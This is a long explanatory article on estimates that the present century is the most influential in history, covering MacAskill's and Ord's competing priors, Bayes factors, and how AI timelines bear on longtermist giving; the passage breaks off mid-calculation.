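# Estimates that this century is the most influential in history, and how AI timelines changed them

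## What the claim says and what a probability of it measures

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time ever, meaning that people alive now can do more to shape the long-run future than people at any other time, past or future. Writers on the subject usually take the "time" to be a century. Most of them are longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future matter most in judging what we do. Since 2019, several philosophers and forecasters have estimated the probability that the hypothesis is true, and their figures range from 0.1–1% to 15–30%. They differ partly because they disagree about the facts, above all about artificial intelligence, and partly because they attach their numbers to different claims.

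The name "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live during the hinge of history, because the world had never changed so fast and humanity would soon have even greater powers to transform itself and its surroundings. If humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, he wrote, it would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he suggested that this might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, since there may be no other intelligent beings to found a galaxy-wide civilisation if humans fail to. The philosopher William MacAskill collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020),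 a working paper that became a book chapter in 2022. He noted that Parfit made the claim in passing in his books, without arguing for or against it.

### Why altruists care about the answer

An altruist can spend money on doing good now or invest it so that someone can spend more later. To a longtermist, the case for investing looks strong at first. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so waiting two centuries would lose almost none of the future one hopes to improve, and the money would grow in the meantime. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year becomes 17,000 times as large in 200 years. If its returns also exceed the growth of the world economy by one percentage point a year, its share of that economy grows sevenfold over the same period. He also counts time spent persuading more people to share one's values as "investment".

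If the present offers many opportunities that later people will lack, they could outweigh all this. In the economist Philip Trammell's model, the good that a philanthropist does at a given time depends on the sum spent, how quickly further spending loses its effect, and a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities then open. MacAskill calls this scale factor "influentialness", shortened here to "influence". It is the expected good that one unit of resources does if spent directly at that time. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

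Even if the present is the most influential time, spending now is justified only if its lead over later times is large enough. On the 5% figure, and ignoring diminishing returns and the chance of losing the fund, a unit spent today has to do more than 17,000 times as much good as a unit spent in 200 years. The chance that the fund will be lost or stop being useful is not small, however. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing its interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, points out that humanity might destroy itself before a trust pays out, or grow so rich that the gift no longer helps anyone much.

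Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, objected to the common assumption that longtermists who expect the decisive time to come later have more reason to save their money. MacAskill's broad sense of investment already weakens that assumption, since it includes recruiting allies for the future, which costs money today.

### MacAskill's two definitions

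Claims that a time is "important" or "critical" are too vague to be assigned a probability. MacAskill first tried to make them more precise in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. He defines one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an additional unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided the recipient spends it on direct work rather than investing it. The unit has to mean the same thing in every period, so he provisionally uses a megajoule of stored energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

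On this definition, how influential a time is depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to shape the whole future of the species but no way of finding out. MacAskill would say that this person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because nobody in that position could have turned resources into expected value. People can be influential without using the opportunity they have. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had great influence even if they kept quiet. "Expected good" depends on the giver's own beliefs. If you think you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well and someone later has an 80% chance, passing the unit on is the better choice.

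The later chapter compares people as well as times, because even in a highly influential century, a farmer in the rural Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that make the century influential. The hypothesis becomes that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. MacAskill suggests that "among the very most influential" could mean among the top million. This is easier to satisfy than a claim to be first, but the hypothesis also requires that an astronomical number of people will live. If humanity dies out in 2150, the hypothesis is false, however much the people of this century could have done to prevent the extinction. MacAskill had already added a similar condition to the 2019 post in a March 2020 correction.

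Both versions claim more than Parfit did. If influence peaked in the year 2300, Parfit would be right about "the next few centuries", but an altruist today would still have a reason to save. MacAskill also considers a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. This claim has a much higher prior probability, and it is closer to what an investor needs to know, since few funds could last longer than that.

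### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Influence in MacAskill's sense, a definition that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has criticised, is some way from what most people mean by importance. Discussions of the subject slide between at least four propositions:

- Transformative AI arrives this century, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
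- This century is extraordinarily important: what happens in it affects the long-run future far more than what happens in an ordinary century.
- This century is the most important of all, past and future.
- This century offers the most influence per unit of resources.

Transformative AI could arrive when forecast and still be one of many upheavals of similar size, in which case this century would be important but there would be no particular reason to rank it first. For some purposes, the ranking hardly matters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the "most important century". *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (2021) gives the phrase two meanings. This could be the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them cease to be the main force in world events and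 have their best chance to influence whatever follows. It could also be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values become fixed for billions of years, which Karnofsky thinks is less likely. He adds that he would still consider his general idea right in an important way if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

That is a fair defence of a warning about high stakes, but it is less useful to somebody deciding when to spend. MacAskill rejects the reply that an enormously influential time is as good as the most influential one, because a longtermist who expects a still more influential time within reach could save resources for it instead.

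A century can also be the most important in history without being the one in which each unit of resources has the most influence. Suppose, in an example adapted from MacAskill's 2019 post, that the 20th century was the most important. Only about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th century, so a single altruist might have had a larger effect on the course of events then. A forecaster can therefore give a high probability to this century being the most important without estimating how much an extra pound or dollar can do in it.

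### Two views that would make the claim true

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that civilisations on many planets acquire the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to limit it or perish. On the time of perils view, humanity entered such a period with nuclear weapons, and new technologies such as synthetic biology add to the danger, but extinction risk will fall to a very low level if we survive, because wisdom catches up with technology or people spread to other planets. The later fall matters as much as the present danger, as the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward*. He supposes a 20% risk of extinction per century while the perils last and, in one case, 0.1% per century afterwards, and works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth as much as 16 centuries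 of human existence at its present value if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty, because humanity will probably die out in a later dangerous century anyway. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, though he sets aside the argument that AI might bring the fall about. On MacAskill's account, the hinge claim also requires that people be unusually able to reduce the risk now, since a danger that nobody can do anything about gives nobody influence.

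Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values or institutions controls the future indefinitely. If such an event is close, people who can affect which values win have more influence than any later generation can. MacAskill associates this view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describe an AI that improves its own intelligence until, perhaps within days or weeks, it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would then determine how every resource within reach is used. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, conclude that such lasting control is probably technically feasible once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. Software does not age, error correction can preserve a record of someone's values for millions of years, and an institution with automated staff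 would face no risk of mutiny. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they went on learning, and they do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution. They define global value lock-in as a sharp reduction in the range of values that powerful actors might ever adopt, while Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses "lock-in" for when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his colleagues also allow that an institution might become more stable gradually, over hundreds of years. Lock-in would then have no clear date, and it would be hard to identify one century as the most influential.

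### Credences and evidence

The published probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief, because history happens only once and nobody can count how often a century like this one turns out to be the most influential. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim thinks it is as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten at random.

A credence in the hinge hypothesis also depends on whether the hypothesis includes the claim that the future will be vast. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to an astronomically large future and, if it comes, a 20% chance that we are among the most influential people in it. Their credence in MacAskill's 2022 hypothesis, which includes both claims, is the product, 10%. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have endorsed the conditional claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Parfit never published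 a credence in the whole hypothesis, but MacAskill infers that it would have been above 10%, because it is hard to believe that humanity is extremely likely to destroy itself.

Most of the arguments about the hypothesis take a Bayesian form. One starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before taking a body of evidence into account, and arrives at a posterior, the probability afterwards. The Bayes factor links the two. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds, which are the probability for the claim divided by the probability against:

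posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

(A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the ratio of the two probabilities after the evidence, which is really the posterior odds. His calculations use the ordinary meaning.)

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and one has heads on both sides. You draw a coin without inspecting it, toss it ten times, and get ten heads. The prior probability that you hold the two-headed coin is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Ten heads are certain with that coin and have a 1 in 1,024 chance with a fair one, so the Bayes factor is 1,024. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives posterior odds of 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%. If the bag had held a million coins, only one of them two-headed, the same ten heads would have given a probability of about 0.1%.

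## The case for a probability of one percent or less

MacAskill argues that the hinge hypothesis starts with such a low probability that even evidence which looks strong leaves it improbable. In 2019 he thought that longtermists generally gave more than 10% to the claim that this is the most influential century ever, and that many of those he knew would have said more than 30%. He defended a more sceptical position, which he called outside-view longtermism. Taking an outside view means reasoning from base rates and long trends, while taking an inside view means reasoning from the mechanisms of the case at hand, such as how an AI system might improve itself.

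### The calculation of 2019

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill takes a trillion years as the end point for civilisation, since the last stars will have formed by then, and supposes a 0.01% chance that civilisation survives that long. That chance alone makes the expected future 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in 1,000,000. He thinks this is too low, because each century has fewer people still to come than the one before, which makes the last century a much weaker candidate than the first. Limiting the candidates to the first tenth of civilisation's history raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

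He then asks how often people would see apparently strong evidence for the hypothesis if it were false. People who really live at the most influential time are, he supposes, certain to see such evidence. For everyone else, he looks back over the past 10,000 years and supposes that people had equally strong-seeming evidence in only one of those hundred centuries. He considers that conservative, given the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. Misleading evidence then has a probability of about 0.01, and the Bayes factor is at most 100:

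1 in 100,000 × 100 = about 1 in 1,000

Raising the probability to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10,000. MacAskill compares this with the evidence from a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. A trial that just meets the usual standard for statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3 on reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal. They mostly concern the future, so they cannot rest on data, and outside critics had done little to test them. MacAskill saw no reason to give them more weight than a well-run trial, and a factor of 10,000 would give them about 3,000 times as much.

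The figure of 100 depends on treating all signs of a momentous time as alike. A Lutheran in 1520 and a physicist in 1945 had very different grounds for thinking their time special. If today's evidence is of a kind that no earlier century had, past false alarms are a weaker guide to whether it is right. One commenter on the post also doubted that there had been so many false alarms, since most people before about 1500 probably saw history as stagnant or cyclical. Another pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both played down the progress of their own time because they thought humanity was young and still catching up. MacAskill replied that such cases show people missing real change, which is no reason to have a high posterior probability.

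He also calculated his prior incorrectly, by dividing one by the expected number of centuries, which gives the wrong answer when the length of the future is uncertain. Suppose civilisation has a 50% chance of ending this century and a 50% chance of lasting a million centuries. The expected length is about half a million centuries, yet the chance that this century is more influential than any later one is at least 50%, because half the time there is no later one. William Kiely, another commenter, raised this problem and added that a prior of 1 in a million for each of the 10 billion centuries in a trillion years would make the probabilities add up to 10,000 instead of 1.

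MacAskill answered, "I think I messed up this bit." In his corrected version, the prior is 1 in *n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and he considers only enormous futures because those matter most to a longtermist. His figures therefore apply to the claim that this is the most influential century of a civilisation with an enormous future. Other critics, above all Toby Ord, objected to treating all centuries alike.

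### Why the claim is "fishy"

People often have good reason to believe something that was very improbable beforehand. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about 1 in 10^68, but you should still believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit from two to ace, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. A fair shuffle was equally unlikely to produce either sequence, but the ordered one has a fairly plausible rival explanation that would make it likely. MacAskill calls this kind of claim "fishy".

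The rival explanation for our believing the hinge hypothesis is that we have reasoned badly. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that our thinking about such questions is unsound, and that unsound thinking would lead us to the hinge hypothesis one time in ten. The probability of reaching it by mistake would then be 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times MacAskill's prior that it is true. These numbers are only illustrative, but when the prior is so low, even people who trust their own judgement have to take the rival explanation seriously. We would not have the same reason for suspicion if we concluded that this was the 1,047th most influential century.

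MacAskill gives several reasons to expect people to overestimate how influential their own time is. Present events are easier to see than future ones, which may involve technologies nobody has imagined. In his 2022 chapter, he quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, himself included, may also be tempted to overstate it. And he thinks people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, from trains and bicycles to genetically modified crops. He admits that these examples are anecdotes and that nobody had systematically studied how often people overreact or underreact. He also dislikes dismissing an argument outright because its supporters may be biased, and instead treats possible bias as a reason to move cautiously from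 the prior.

The argument also counts against the scenario, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligent AI settles the whole future, if that is supposed to happen this century. The hinge hypothesis would then be true, so anyone who finds the hypothesis incredible has to find that version of the scenario incredible too. By the same logic, someone with strong independent reasons to expect such an AI soon could conclude that the prior was too low.

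### Where the range of 0.1% to 1% comes from

MacAskill published his estimate in a footnote to the 2019 post's list of general ways in which the present is unusual. We live early in human history, when people can still shape the values of many later generations. Economic growth is exceptionally fast, and the long-run trend suggests that it will soon reach its highest rate ever and then slow down. All of humanity lives on one planet, which makes cooperation easier and extinction more likely. Based on these outside-view considerations, he puts his posterior between 0.1% and 1%, though he says the interval "feels very made-up and very unstable".

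With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the considerations on this list must have a combined Bayes factor of between 100 and 1,000. The upper end is ten times what his calculation from past false alarms would allow, and the post does not reconcile the two.

In the 2022 chapter, MacAskill gives the most weight to fast economic growth. He calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth close to the present rate must therefore stop within that time. There is some reason to think that the most influential time will come while growth is still fast, because people then discover new technologies faster and are more likely to find a decisive one. Someone who gives this even a 10% chance should give at least a 10% chance to the most influential time falling within this 10,000-year period.

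He does not convert this into a probability for the present century, but if the 10% is spread evenly over 10,000 years, each century gets 0.1%, the bottom of his 2019 range. The result is sensitive to both the 10% and the 10,000 years. A 50% chance spread over 1,000 years would give each century 5%.

MacAskill's reservations about the argument from growth are that it does not favour this century over the next few, and that rapid change makes it harder for longtermists to carry out plans that take centuries. He gives the example of someone who had fought to make Betamax the standard video format instead of VHS. They would have achieved little, because DVDs arrived soon afterwards, but in a stagnant world the winning format might have lasted for thousands of years.

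MacAskill gave this example in a podcast interview published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He explained that the range of 0.1% to 1% reflected the outside-view arguments. He was unsure how far the inside-view arguments about AI and other technologies should raise it, but put the result at "less than 10%". His overall credence in January 2020 could therefore have been several times the published range. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought the range was too low and expected the debate to settle closer to 10%.

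MacAskill also said that it made little difference whether the prior was one in a million or one in a trillion. A longer future makes it less likely in advance that we are the most influential people, but it also makes our being so early more unusual. If early people tend to have more influence, learning that we are among them should raise the probability by a correspondingly larger factor. He thought that how much larger was still in dispute, and he wanted people to put numbers on the competing models.

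### Counting people instead of centuries

The 2022 version of the hypothesis is about the most influential people instead of the most influential century. Its prior is based on the self-sampling assumption, which says that, before considering other evidence, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, if you live in Scotland, the prior probability that you are among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

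The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, so MacAskill estimates that even a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion future people. If people also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with the same number around each star, the total would be a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

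Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 would require a Bayes factor of about 10 million. That assumption is generous, because a hundred trillion is only a hundredth of his own figure for a small population that never leaves the Earth.

These priors are far lower than those of 2019 partly because being among the million most influential people is a stricter condition than living in the most influential century. Even if this century were the most influential, most of the billions of people living in it would not be among the top million. The probability that a random person is in that group can therefore be much lower than the probability that the group lives now. An altruist deciding when to spend also already knows that they have money, education and a concern for the distant future, so they are not a random person.

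The chapter discusses humanity's confinement to one planet at more length than the post did. In a small civilisation, each person has a larger share of the resources and can communicate with almost everyone else at once. MacAskill thinks this should raise the probability substantially. But he doubts that spreading to other planets would make humanity much safer, because the risk of a major asteroid collision is only about 1 in 100 million a year and a hostile superintelligence could probably follow people to another planet. He also thinks that humanity may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case many other centuries would have the same advantage as this one.

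MacAskill concludes that influence could plausibly peak in the next few millennia, but that we are "quite unlikely" to be among the most influential people. He gives no figure for this claim or for the restricted claim that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years. Ben Snodin criticised the omission in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* and wished that MacAskill had discussed the choice of prior in more detail.

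The missing figure matters most for the restricted claim, because the prior no longer settles the question. If all ten centuries of the coming millennium were equally likely to be the most influential, this one would have a prior of 10%. Snodin suggests a different test, which assumes that the next 1,000 years will include a 20-year period when altruists should spend their money instead of saving it. The prior that we are in that period now is 1 in 50. Snodin thinks this justifies scepticism but is not overwhelming, and that it would probably justify spending some money now. MacAskill's objection to the restricted claim is that being early, living on one planet and growing fast will describe the next few centuries almost as well as this one.

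### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill makes an inductive argument that does not depend on a prior. He argues that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they have learned more, and that they will keep learning, so later people should be more influential than we are.

MacAskill begins with the year 1600. An educated European of the time believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed in piles of straw, regarded slavery as natural, and had no idea how long humanity might last. Almost any longtermist would prefer that this person had passed money on to us instead of trying to improve the distant future directly. The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks passing the money on would still have been better. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, which deals with how to value the lives of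 people who might or might not exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Large gaps in knowledge remain. Nobody knows, for instance, how well civilisation would recover from a disaster that killed most people, or how to forecast reliably more than a few years ahead.

This does not mean that altruists should wait for ever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

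Part of the argument depends on whether moral views improve or merely change. A Victorian who cared only about Victorian values would have had little reason to leave money to people with different values. MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, and so expects later generations to know more of them. Snodin is more open to the possibility that moral views are only fashions, in which case recent societies seem wiser to us only because they think as we do.

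In a comment on the 2019 post, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, challenged MacAskill's premise that a longtermist a few decades earlier would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman answered that a movement looking for threats to humanity would have found both, because Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other founders of computing had discussed the possibility of human-level AI, and people had worried about engineered plagues since the early 20th century.

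Shulman also argued that knowledge is only one factor in how much good extra resources can do. The first people in a field have the best opportunities, so founding the study of AI safety does more good per person than enlarging it by 1% later. Each person's share of influence falls as the population grows, and the longer civilisation lasts, the more likely it is that extinction or lock-in has already determined the long-run future. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than now for an altruist to work directly on long-run risks.

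MacAskill conceded that his claim about earlier decades was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He also agreed that his list should have included smaller populations and the chance of an earlier lock-in, which he considered powerful considerations. But he did not accept that they must matter more than knowledge. He argued that if people cannot predict the effects of their actions until they have computers the size of solar systems, nobody before then has any influence, however small the population.

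In the January 2020 interview, he still preferred to send resources forward from any past date. He said an altruist in the 1950s would probably have concentrated on nuclear war, and one in the 1980s might have turned to nanotechnology. By Ord's estimates, AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The main exception he allowed was the fight against fascism and Stalinism, because to control the future, an ideology would only have to last until a lock-in became possible.

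Shulman and MacAskill disagree about whether influence rose between 1960 and 2020, so the trend itself is uncertain. Even if influence did rise, that is weak evidence against the hinge hypothesis. If lock-in is near, influence should rise as people learn more and then fall sharply once lock-in has happened, so both sides would expect a long rise up to the present. The argument is more effective against somebody who thinks the present is special for no particular reason than against somebody who can point to a technology that would end the trend.

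### The simulation argument

The 2019 post also makes a simulation argument, which the chapter leaves out. Future historians with enough computing power might run detailed simulations of the past, and would probably choose its most important periods, just as historians today study the industrial revolution more than 4th-century Indonesia. Someone who seems to live at the hinge of history is therefore more likely than other people to be in a simulation. Reducing extinction risk in a simulation would probably do less good, because the simulated world may not last long and its makers can run another one afterwards. On this argument, apparent evidence for the hinge hypothesis should not greatly raise the probability that we live at the hinge and are not simulated, which is the probability that matters to an altruist.

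MacAskill regarded this as a special case of the argument from fishiness. He was reluctant to put much weight on it and preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for the hinge hypothesis are weak.

Shulman's reply concerns what one should do and does not challenge the probability of being simulated. Suppose that people at the real hinge can affect 10^60 future people and that historians simulate them 10^50 times, while people at an ordinary time can affect 10^55 and appear in 10^42 simulations. Someone who seems to live at the hinge is then almost certainly simulated. But the simulated copies can affect only their own lives, so nearly all the good that such people can do comes from the few who are real. A policy of acting as if one were real therefore does the most good overall.

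MacAskill accepted that a low credence in really living at the hinge, rather than in a simulation of it, might leave the best course of action unchanged. He thought the argument could still matter when comparing times, because people at the most influential time might be 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as people at the 20th most influential, without having 1,000 times as much influence. Another commenter answered that this comparison depends on a questionable combination of the self-sampling assumption and causal decision theory, which counts only what one's own act causes. The commenter argued that if all the copies choose alike, and each takes that into account, the most influential time again ranks first.

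### Extinction risk and AI in 2020

MacAskill gave low probabilities to both the hinge hypothesis and existential catastrophe. In Wiblin and Harris, he said he had reduced his probability of an existential catastrophe in the 21st century from 20% to 1%. The earlier figure had come mostly from deferring to Ord, but he decided to form his own view while preparing a book on longtermism, with the working title *What We Owe the Future*.

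He gave several reasons for starting between 0.1% and 1%. If the future resembled the past century, he would not go above 0.1%. Governments have an enormous interest in keeping their citizens alive, and he thought societies were usually too cautious about new technology. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 95% of people by 2100 at about 0.5%, and extinction is less likely still. He expected 90% of the remaining risk to come from wartime, when states are most likely to act against their own interests.

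This range has the same numbers as his estimate for the hinge hypothesis, but it applies to a different claim. A century could be the most influential in history and still have a small chance of extinction, if people decided during it which values would last.

AI was the largest source of disagreement. Wiblin thought there was definitely more than a 1% chance that people would build an AI that killed everyone or took control from them. Setting AI aside, he found MacAskill's figure very plausible. MacAskill said that AI still seemed very important but stood out less than before. He had relied heavily on the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a very powerful system takes a command literally, with disastrous results. That argument seemed to him to fit deep learning poorly, because developers train a system gradually and can watch how it behaves as it improves. Researchers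 such as Paul Christiano had since offered different reasons for concern, but mostly in a few blog posts, and MacAskill thought such a large claim needed a more thorough public case. Without that case, he thought AI might be as important as electricity or steel, neither of which threatened human survival.

He gave about a 10% chance that economic growth would suddenly shift to a much faster rate in the next century, most likely because of AI or human genetic enhancement, and said that such a shift would make lock-in considerably more likely. Even without advanced AI, a dictator might achieve lock-in by cloning himself and choosing the most loyal of a thousand clones as his successor.

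But he was not convinced that faster growth would make this century the most influential. People who lived through the beginnings of farming or industry could not have known how to steer the long-run future, and we might not know either. He also thought it would be very bad for effective altruists to stake everything on AI arriving soon, which he considered "quite unlikely". He has since come to expect transformative AI sooner and moved towards the hinge hypothesis.

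## The case for a higher starting probability

Toby Ord agreed with MacAskill that no available evidence could overcome a prior as low as 1 in 100,000, but he thought the prior was wrong. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that an equally reasonable prior gives this century a 5% or 2.5% chance of containing an event that settles the long-run future. He reached these figures without evidence about AI or other technologies.

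### Ord's calculation

MacAskill's prior gives the same probability to every century in a fixed stretch of time. Ord objects that nobody knows where the stretch ends. He argues that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, the probability should shrink with distance instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. He adds that it should also shrink because extinction or a permanent lock-in rules out any later event of the same kind.

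Suppose each century has a 1% chance of such an event, provided it has not happened already. The chance that it first happens in century 1 is 1%, but for century 100 it is only about 0.37%, because the event may well have happened earlier. The probability falls over time even though no century is more dangerous than another.

Nobody knows the real chance per century. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and gives more weight to low values as uneventful periods go by. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

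1 / (*n* + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, the chance that this century contains one is 1 in 2,002. Ord rounds this to 1 in 2,000, since the extra 2 depends only on how one divides up time. He prefers the Jeffreys prior, which starts with more weight on values near 0 and 1 than on those in between. It gives 1 / (2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past centuries, or about 1 in 4,000. These figures are 50 and 25 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000.

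The biggest increase comes from counting lives instead of years. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a later essay loosely based on Ord's argument, explains why this might make sense. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year, so someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has a 0.03% chance of being alive for the largest. But people have to invent new weapons, so these were far more likely to appear in the 20th century than around 184,500 BC, when very few people were alive. Ord estimates that a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. He therefore treats the next century as a twentieth of human history, which gives 5% with Laplace's rule and 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Another commenter counted the total years people have lived instead of lives, and got about 1 in 7 and 1 in 14 respectively.

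Ord thought the available evidence could easily raise these figures above 10%. He also said that his prior gives the event an equal chance of happening in centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. That is true only if the event has not happened by the start of each period, in which case Laplace's rule gives it about a 90% chance of happening before the end. Ord later admitted that, with chances this high, the event should probably have happened long ago.

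### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill agreed that earlier people are more likely to have great influence and that there was a strong case for counting people, but he still distrusted the result. He thought it would be extraordinary for the fate of the universe to be decided around now with hardly anyone noticing, and a prior that made this unremarkable seemed to him like a trick.

MacAskill's main objection was that he and Ord were assigning priors to different propositions. Ord's 5% is the probability that a lock-in or extinction event happens this century. MacAskill was asking whether this is the most influential century, or whether he is one of the most influential people. If you treat possibilities as equally likely in several questions at once, your answers can contradict one another, so you have to choose which questions to do it for. MacAskill prefers his own question because he knows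 how often the answer is yes. Exactly one person is the most influential, whatever the total population turns out to be. His question is also closer to what an altruist needs to know, since a lock-in could be likely this century even if only later people would have known how to influence it.

He tested Laplace's rule on other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people would follow. The probabilities also fail to add up. Suppose you know that exactly three people will ever live. The rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it is not the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it is neither of them, the third has a 1/4 chance:

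1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

One of the three must be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Under Ord's prior they add up to three quarters, and the remaining quarter is the chance that the event happens to none of them. That is reasonable for a lock-in, which may never come, but impossible for a ranking, because someone always ranks first. The example supports MacAskill's claim that the two priors answer different questions, but it does not show that Ord's prior is wrong for lock-in.

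Laplace's rule also depends on when one starts counting. The chance for this century is about 1 in 100 if one starts with the first farms, about 100 centuries ago, but more than 1 in 5 if one starts with the industrial revolution, less than three centuries ago. MacAskill thought his own prior handled this better, because its answer changes only when the question does. For example, a person is more likely to be the funniest in Britain than the funniest in the world, but those are different claims. Someone pointed out in reply that the start date matters less when one counts lives rather than centuries, because so few people lived in the earliest periods.

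MacAskill was less confident about his last worry, that the rule could be applied to too many hypotheses. Nobody has yet locked in utilitarian, Kantian or fascist values, so the rule would give each of these the same probability as lock-in in general. With enough such hypotheses, it would seem almost certain that at least one will come true this century.

### Ord's answers

Ord replied that his weak claim was that the prior should decline over time. His strong claim was that it should decline as Laplace's rule implies, so that the chance of the event first happening in century *n* is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². He offered the strong claim mainly as an illustration. MacAskill seemed to accept the weak one, which left open how fast the prior should decline. Ord thought that until they settled this, neither of them could reach his own conclusion from priors alone.

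He would use Laplace's rule where the size of the population is radically uncertain or where an early event prevents later ones, but not to find the strongest person in a population of known size.

To deal with the overlapping hypotheses, he suggested first estimating how long it would take for each kind of event to have a 50% chance of having happened. The estimate should be longer for a fascist lock-in than for lock-in in general, because fascism is only one of the ways lock-in could happen. Laplace's rule then only adjusts the estimate as time passes without the event. This answers the objection, but the 5% now depends on a starting estimate that the rule does not provide. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the starting estimate is a 50% chance of lock-in after a trillion lives, Ord's 5% falls to less than 0.5%.

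Ord also argued that MacAskill's prior rules out too much. If humanity dies out in the next hundred years, this century would unsurprisingly be more influential than any later one. A prior that makes the hinge hypothesis almost impossible therefore makes extinction or permanent lock-in this century almost impossible too, and hardly any evidence could change that. Yet MacAskill's starting assumption, a 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years, is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction this century. Ord compared this to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure of one theory of the universe because of a rule about priors that he sees no need to test it by experiment.

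MacAskill's corrected prior avoids this objection because it applies only to civilisations with an enormous future, but it does not settle how likely such a future is.

### The problem of the quiet past

A commenter asked Ord how likely his prior made it that the most influential century was already in the past. "Quite high," he answered, and added that this was a problem for his prior that MacAskill's did not have. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through *n* periods without the event is:

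1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1 / (*n* + 1)

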